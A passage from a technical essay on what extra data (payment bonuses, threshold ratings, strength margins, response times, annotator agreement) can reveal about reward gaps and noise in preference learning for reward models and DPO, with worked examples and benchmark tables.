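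A bonus can also expose a wrong reward. In state B of the two-roads example, only 20% of drivers took the faster inland road. Suppose someone pays drivers to take it, and the payment is worth as much to them as saving ten minutes, or one unit of reward:

| Explanation of choices in B | Share taking the inland road, no payment | Share taking it, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers like the coast (gap −0.63, β = 2.2) | 20% | 69% |
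| Drivers choose at random (β = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Drivers prefer the inland road but choose against it (gap 1, β = −1.39) | 20% | 6% |

The payment distinguishes the explanation with a negative β from the one in which drivers like the coast, but only because the analyst assumes that drivers want money, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Absolute ratings

A bonus of known value is hard to attach to a chatbot's answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead adds labels that record whether each response passes two fixed quality thresholds.

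In their model, the perceived quality of a response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and both can differ between responses. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine r and s. Adding a constant to every r changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, this multiplier can also differ from prompt to prompt, just as the reward scale can differ between states when β(s) is free.

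The thresholds remove this freedom. If they are τ₁ and τ₂, a response passes threshold τ with probability Φ((r − τ)/s). Applying the inverse of Φ to the two pass rates gives two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1:

| Response | Rated acceptable | Rated good | z₁ and z₂ | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
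| A | 93% | 69% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 69% | 50% | 0.5 and 0 | 2 | 1 |

The model predicts that A beats B 59% of the time. Doubling every r and s would leave this prediction unchanged but raise the share of people who rate A as good from 69% to 84%. The thresholds should be far enough apart that the two pass rates differ clearly, but not so extreme that almost everyone gives the same answer.

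Labels such as "good" must also mean the same thing everywhere. Suppose A and B answer different prompts, and people are stricter about B's prompt, so "good" requires a quality of 2 there. The same pass rates then imply that B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. An analyst who assumes a threshold of 1 will halve both numbers and wrongly rank B below A.

Fang and colleagues did not get their threshold labels from people. They scored each response with another reward model, called Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They then trained reward models on four preference datasets and tested how often these picked the better response on two benchmarks. These are some of the results for a model with three billion parameters:

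| Training data | Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Variable noise, no thresholds | Variable noise, DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Variable noise alone made little difference. Adding thresholds helped a lot on RewardBench but hardly at all on PPE-P, where plain Bradley–Terry still performed better after training on MultiPref.

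Even the large gains don't show that the model separated reward from noise, because the labels also carry the judge's opinion about which responses are good, and none of the baselines had that information. The proof also assumes that the labels reflect the same varying perceptions that drive people's comparisons. But a reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its labels can't show how much people's opinions of that response vary. The network can estimate the spread only from how labels differ among responses it represents similarly, so a large fitted s may just mean that the judge is hard to predict.

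In simulations where Fang and colleagues drew the labels and comparisons from the same distribution of perceived quality, the thresholds improved the estimates of both r and s. The advantage remained when they corrupted up to 40% of the labels.

They also used the reward models to train a language model and had another reward model judge its responses. Response quality soon fell with the variable-noise model that had no thresholds, but stayed stable with the versions that had them. This stability is useful in practice, but the judge's extra information could again explain it.

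### Strength ratings

Some datasets record how strongly an annotator preferred one response to another, for example on a scale from 1 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses these ratings to let noise vary by prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of weight λ and solves it for the reward, which gives λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses, so the language model's probabilities imply a reward gap for each pair.

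Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt its own temperature, q, which equals 1/β(s) with the prompt as the state. They convert each strength rating into a margin that the reward gap should exceed, and train on the score

(gap − margin) / q

If the margins are known in units of reward, they can play the same role as a bonus. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scores for one prompt determine its temperature if and only if no set of fixed numbers, one per response, makes every margin equal the preferred response's number minus the other's. If such numbers exist, changes in the rewards can offset the margins, and the scores don't determine the temperature.

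For example, suppose a prompt has three responses, the true temperature is 2, and every margin is 1:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a over c | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For any rewards, the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c equals the gap between a and c. Adding the scores for a over b and b over c, then subtracting the score for a over c, therefore cancels the rewards and leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/q = −1/q. The scores give 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so q = 2.

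If the margin for a over c were 2, the margins would cancel too. The scores would be 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and gaps of 3, 1 and 4 with a temperature of 4 would produce the same scores.

Comparing the same two responses with two different known margins determines the temperature. The known bonus is an example, since a bonus of 1 acts as a margin of −1. A single comparison cannot determine the temperature, even if it is repeated with the same margin, because the analyst can always assign the margin to the preferred response and zero to the other. With a margin of 1, for example, a gap of 2 at temperature 2 gives a score of 0.5, and so does a gap of 1.5 at temperature 1.

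Existing datasets rarely meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues found that, excluding a few records that compare a response with itself, none of the 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data met it, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 did. Even for those 12, the data contain ratings rather than the scores the theorem requires.

The theorem also requires margins in units of reward, and annotators may not rate strength that way. "Much better" could mean that the reward gap is large, or that it is large compared with the noise. In the second case, the score is gap/q minus the margin, so doubling both the gap and the temperature leaves the score unchanged, and no set of comparisons can separate them. Category boundaries that vary freely by prompt create the same ambiguity, as they do for absolute ratings.

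Khorasani and colleagues checked what the HelpSteer3 ratings measure by leaving out one annotator at a time. When the others all preferred the same response, the left-out annotator agreed 96.4% of the time if the others' average rating was weak and 100% of the time if it was strong. The ratings therefore carry information, but the result fits either meaning of "much better".

### What the learned prompt temperature measures

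Since most prompts have only one comparison, Khorasani and colleagues fit a single network that predicts temperature from features of the prompt. They split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. Each pilot model then computes reward gaps for the group it wasn't trained on. The network learns from the differences between these gaps and the margins, with temperatures limited to the range 0.5 to 2. It stays fixed while the final language model trains.

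When a pilot's reward gap falls short of the margin, the fitted temperature tends to be higher. Either noisy annotation or an error in the pilot can cause the shortfall. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the fitted temperature may reflect annotators' uncertainty, a difficult task, unclear instructions or other pilot errors with no clear interpretation. A free β(s) can absorb errors in a misspecified reward in the same way.

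They show how response length can cause one such error. DPO's implied reward is a sum over tokens (words or parts of words), so its size can depend on length. They construct two prompts with the same margins, the same implied reward gap per token and the same average response length, but make the lengths vary more for one prompt. The fit gives that prompt a higher temperature. Dividing each response's implied reward by the response's number of tokens removes the difference.

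Learned temperatures improved the final language model most when Khorasani and colleagues also made this length correction. They trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, and a Skywork reward model compared their responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO:

| Training method | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate against DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
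| Margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Margins and learned temperatures | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Margins and length correction | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Margins, length correction and learned temperatures | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Without the length correction, learned temperatures added about one percentage point. With it, they added six to nine points, and the full method won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the version without learned temperatures. The main results come from a single random seed, so training again might change the differences. A better language model also doesn't show that the temperatures measure noise, because giving less weight to prompts that the pilots handle badly could help even if noise isn't the cause.

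### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to recover preferences without assuming a particular noise distribution. In its model, the difference in how good two options seem varies between occasions, and its average is the true reward gap. The person picks whichever option seems better at the time, and decides faster when the difference is larger.

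Suppose a person has faced options a and b many times. The theorem says that a has at least as high a reward as b if, for every time limit t,

p × F_a(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_b(t)

Here p is the share of choices that went to a, F_a(t) is the fraction of those choices made within time t, and F_b(t) is the same fraction for b. In other words, for every t, the person chose a within time t at least as often as b.

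To prove this, let D be how much better a seems than b on a given occasion. Choosing a within time t means that D is at least some positive number v, and choosing b within the same time means that D is at most −v. Under the condition, then, D is at least as likely to be above v as below −v, for every v. The reward gap is the mean of D, which equals the area under the curve of P(D > v) minus the area under the curve of P(D < −v), with v running from zero upward. The first area is at least as large as the second, so the reward gap can't be negative.

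The time condition protects against an error that choice shares can't reveal. In an earlier example, a was better by 1, but the random error was −1.5 with probability 80% and +6 otherwise. Option b then seems better by 0.5 on 80% of occasions, and a seems better by 7 on the rest. If a decision takes 10/|D| seconds, the person takes 20 seconds to choose b and 1.4 seconds to choose a. Most choices favor b, but all the fast ones favor a, so the condition doesn't hold for either option. The analyst draws no conclusion and avoids the wrong one. (The theorem requires a distribution without gaps, but filling the gaps with a tiny probability would barely change the numbers.)

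If noise is symmetric, as it is under softmax with any positive β(s), the option with the higher reward always meets the condition. An analyst with enough data therefore loses nothing by using this more cautious test instead of checking which option gets the majority.

### Comparing gaps across states

If the noise is symmetric, an analyst can also use response times to tell which of two reward gaps is larger, even if the noise differs between them. The analyst finds the time by which the person has chosen the better option in half of all trials, including those in which they chose the worse one. Because D exceeds its mean in half of trials, this is how long a decision takes when D equals the true gap. A shorter time therefore means a larger gap.

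Using the same rule of 10/|D| seconds, the earlier quiet and noisy states would give:

| State | Gap | β(s) | Chance of taking the better option | Median time of those choices | Time by which half of all trials reach the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 73% | 6.4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Noisy | 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 1.9 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Noisy, if y were worth only 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 53% | 2.2 seconds | 20 seconds |

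The last column ranks the three gaps correctly, although ranking by choice shares puts the quiet state first. The ordinary median doesn't work because noise also speeds up decisions by creating large momentary differences. By that measure, even a gap of 0.5 in the noisy state looks larger than a gap of 1 in the quiet one.

This comparison requires D and speed to be related in the same way in both states. Suppose the noisy state is a crowded shop where every decision takes three times as long. The 5 seconds become 15, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the gap is smaller there than in the quiet state. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) shows in general how assumptions about this relation determine what response times can reveal.

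A tired person may also sometimes click at random without reading. If these clicks are equally fast and equally common for both options, they add the same amount to both sides of the theorem's condition, so the inferred order stays the same. But they change the time by which half of all trials reach the better option, so gaps measured in tired and rested states can't be compared.

*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* reports that the published version of the theory, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), includes a test on snack choices. The method correctly predicted 81% of choices between pairs that the analysts had not used to infer preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then applied it to two sets of choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% of the new choices in one set and 72% in the other, while standard models with specific formulas for utility and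 noise predicted at most 60% and 59%.

The gamble tests assumed symmetric noise, because without that assumption the theorem may leave some pairs unranked. They used choices and response times involving a common third option to infer the order of two options. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted choice frequencies instead, which required assuming that the noise had the same distribution for every pair, the advantage over standard models disappeared. All these tests measure how well the method predicts choices, since nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

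The method also needs accurately recorded response times from people who face the same choice many times. Most preference data for language models don't meet this requirement.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response times without needing repeated choices for each comparison. They divide comparisons into groups in which speed should mean roughly the same thing, such as comparisons made by one annotator. Within each group, they rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest and train a reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster ones. The training rule uses a softmax model of rankings, which becomes Bradley–Terry when a group contains only one comparison.

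They tested this on simulated choices and response times, with a random difference in speed between groups. Their method needed 61 to 83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry trained on all of it. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the improvement came from the times and not from the new training rule.

Grouping causes a problem when noise varies by state. To learn whether the gap is larger in the noisy state than in the quiet one, the method needs both comparisons in the same group or other comparisons that link the options. But if speed depends on the state as well as on the gap, putting both states in one group can produce the wrong ranking. Grouping by annotator removes differences between fast and slow people, but not between an annotator's careful and careless answers.

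Kaufmann and colleagues' method can use any signal of preference strength. For language models, they used agreement among annotators, and they report that the method also made learning more data-efficient in that setting. Agreement is easier to collect than reliable response times, but it doesn't remove the confound because it is another measure of choice shares.

Suppose all annotators share the same values and the same β(s). In the quiet state, each takes the better option 73% of the time, so two annotators agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. In the noisy state, they agree only 53% of the time, even though the reward gap is twice as large. Ranking the comparisons by agreement therefore puts the smaller gap first, the same mistake a model with a constant β makes.

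Agreement can still improve a reward model, because vote counts distinguish a 9-to-1 vote from a 6-to-4 vote and the majority label does not. But the counts give information about β(s) times the reward gap. To treat higher agreement as a larger gap, the analyst has to assume that noise is the same for all comparisons in a group. The analyst also has to assume that annotators have similar tastes, because they may disagree even when each has a strong and steady preference.

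### What each kind of data identifies

| Data added to choices | What they identify | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus of known value | β(s) and the reward gap, in units of the bonus | People value the bonus as supposed, it adds to the reward, and it doesn't change the noise |
| Ratings against two thresholds | The mean and spread of each response's perceived quality, in units set by the thresholds | Perceived quality is normally distributed, thresholds mean the same everywhere, and ratings and comparisons reflect the same perceptions |
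| Strength ratings used as known margins | A prompt's temperature and reward gaps, if changes in the rewards can't absorb the margins | Margins are known in units of reward, and all comparisons for a prompt share one temperature |
| Response times, any noise with mean zero | Which of two options has the higher reward, when the time condition holds | Larger momentary differences lead to faster choices |
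| Response times, symmetric noise | Which of two reward gaps is larger, even if noise differs | The relation between momentary differences and speed is the same in both states |
| Agreement among annotators | β(s) times the reward gap | Annotators share tastes; comparing gap sizes also requires equal noise |
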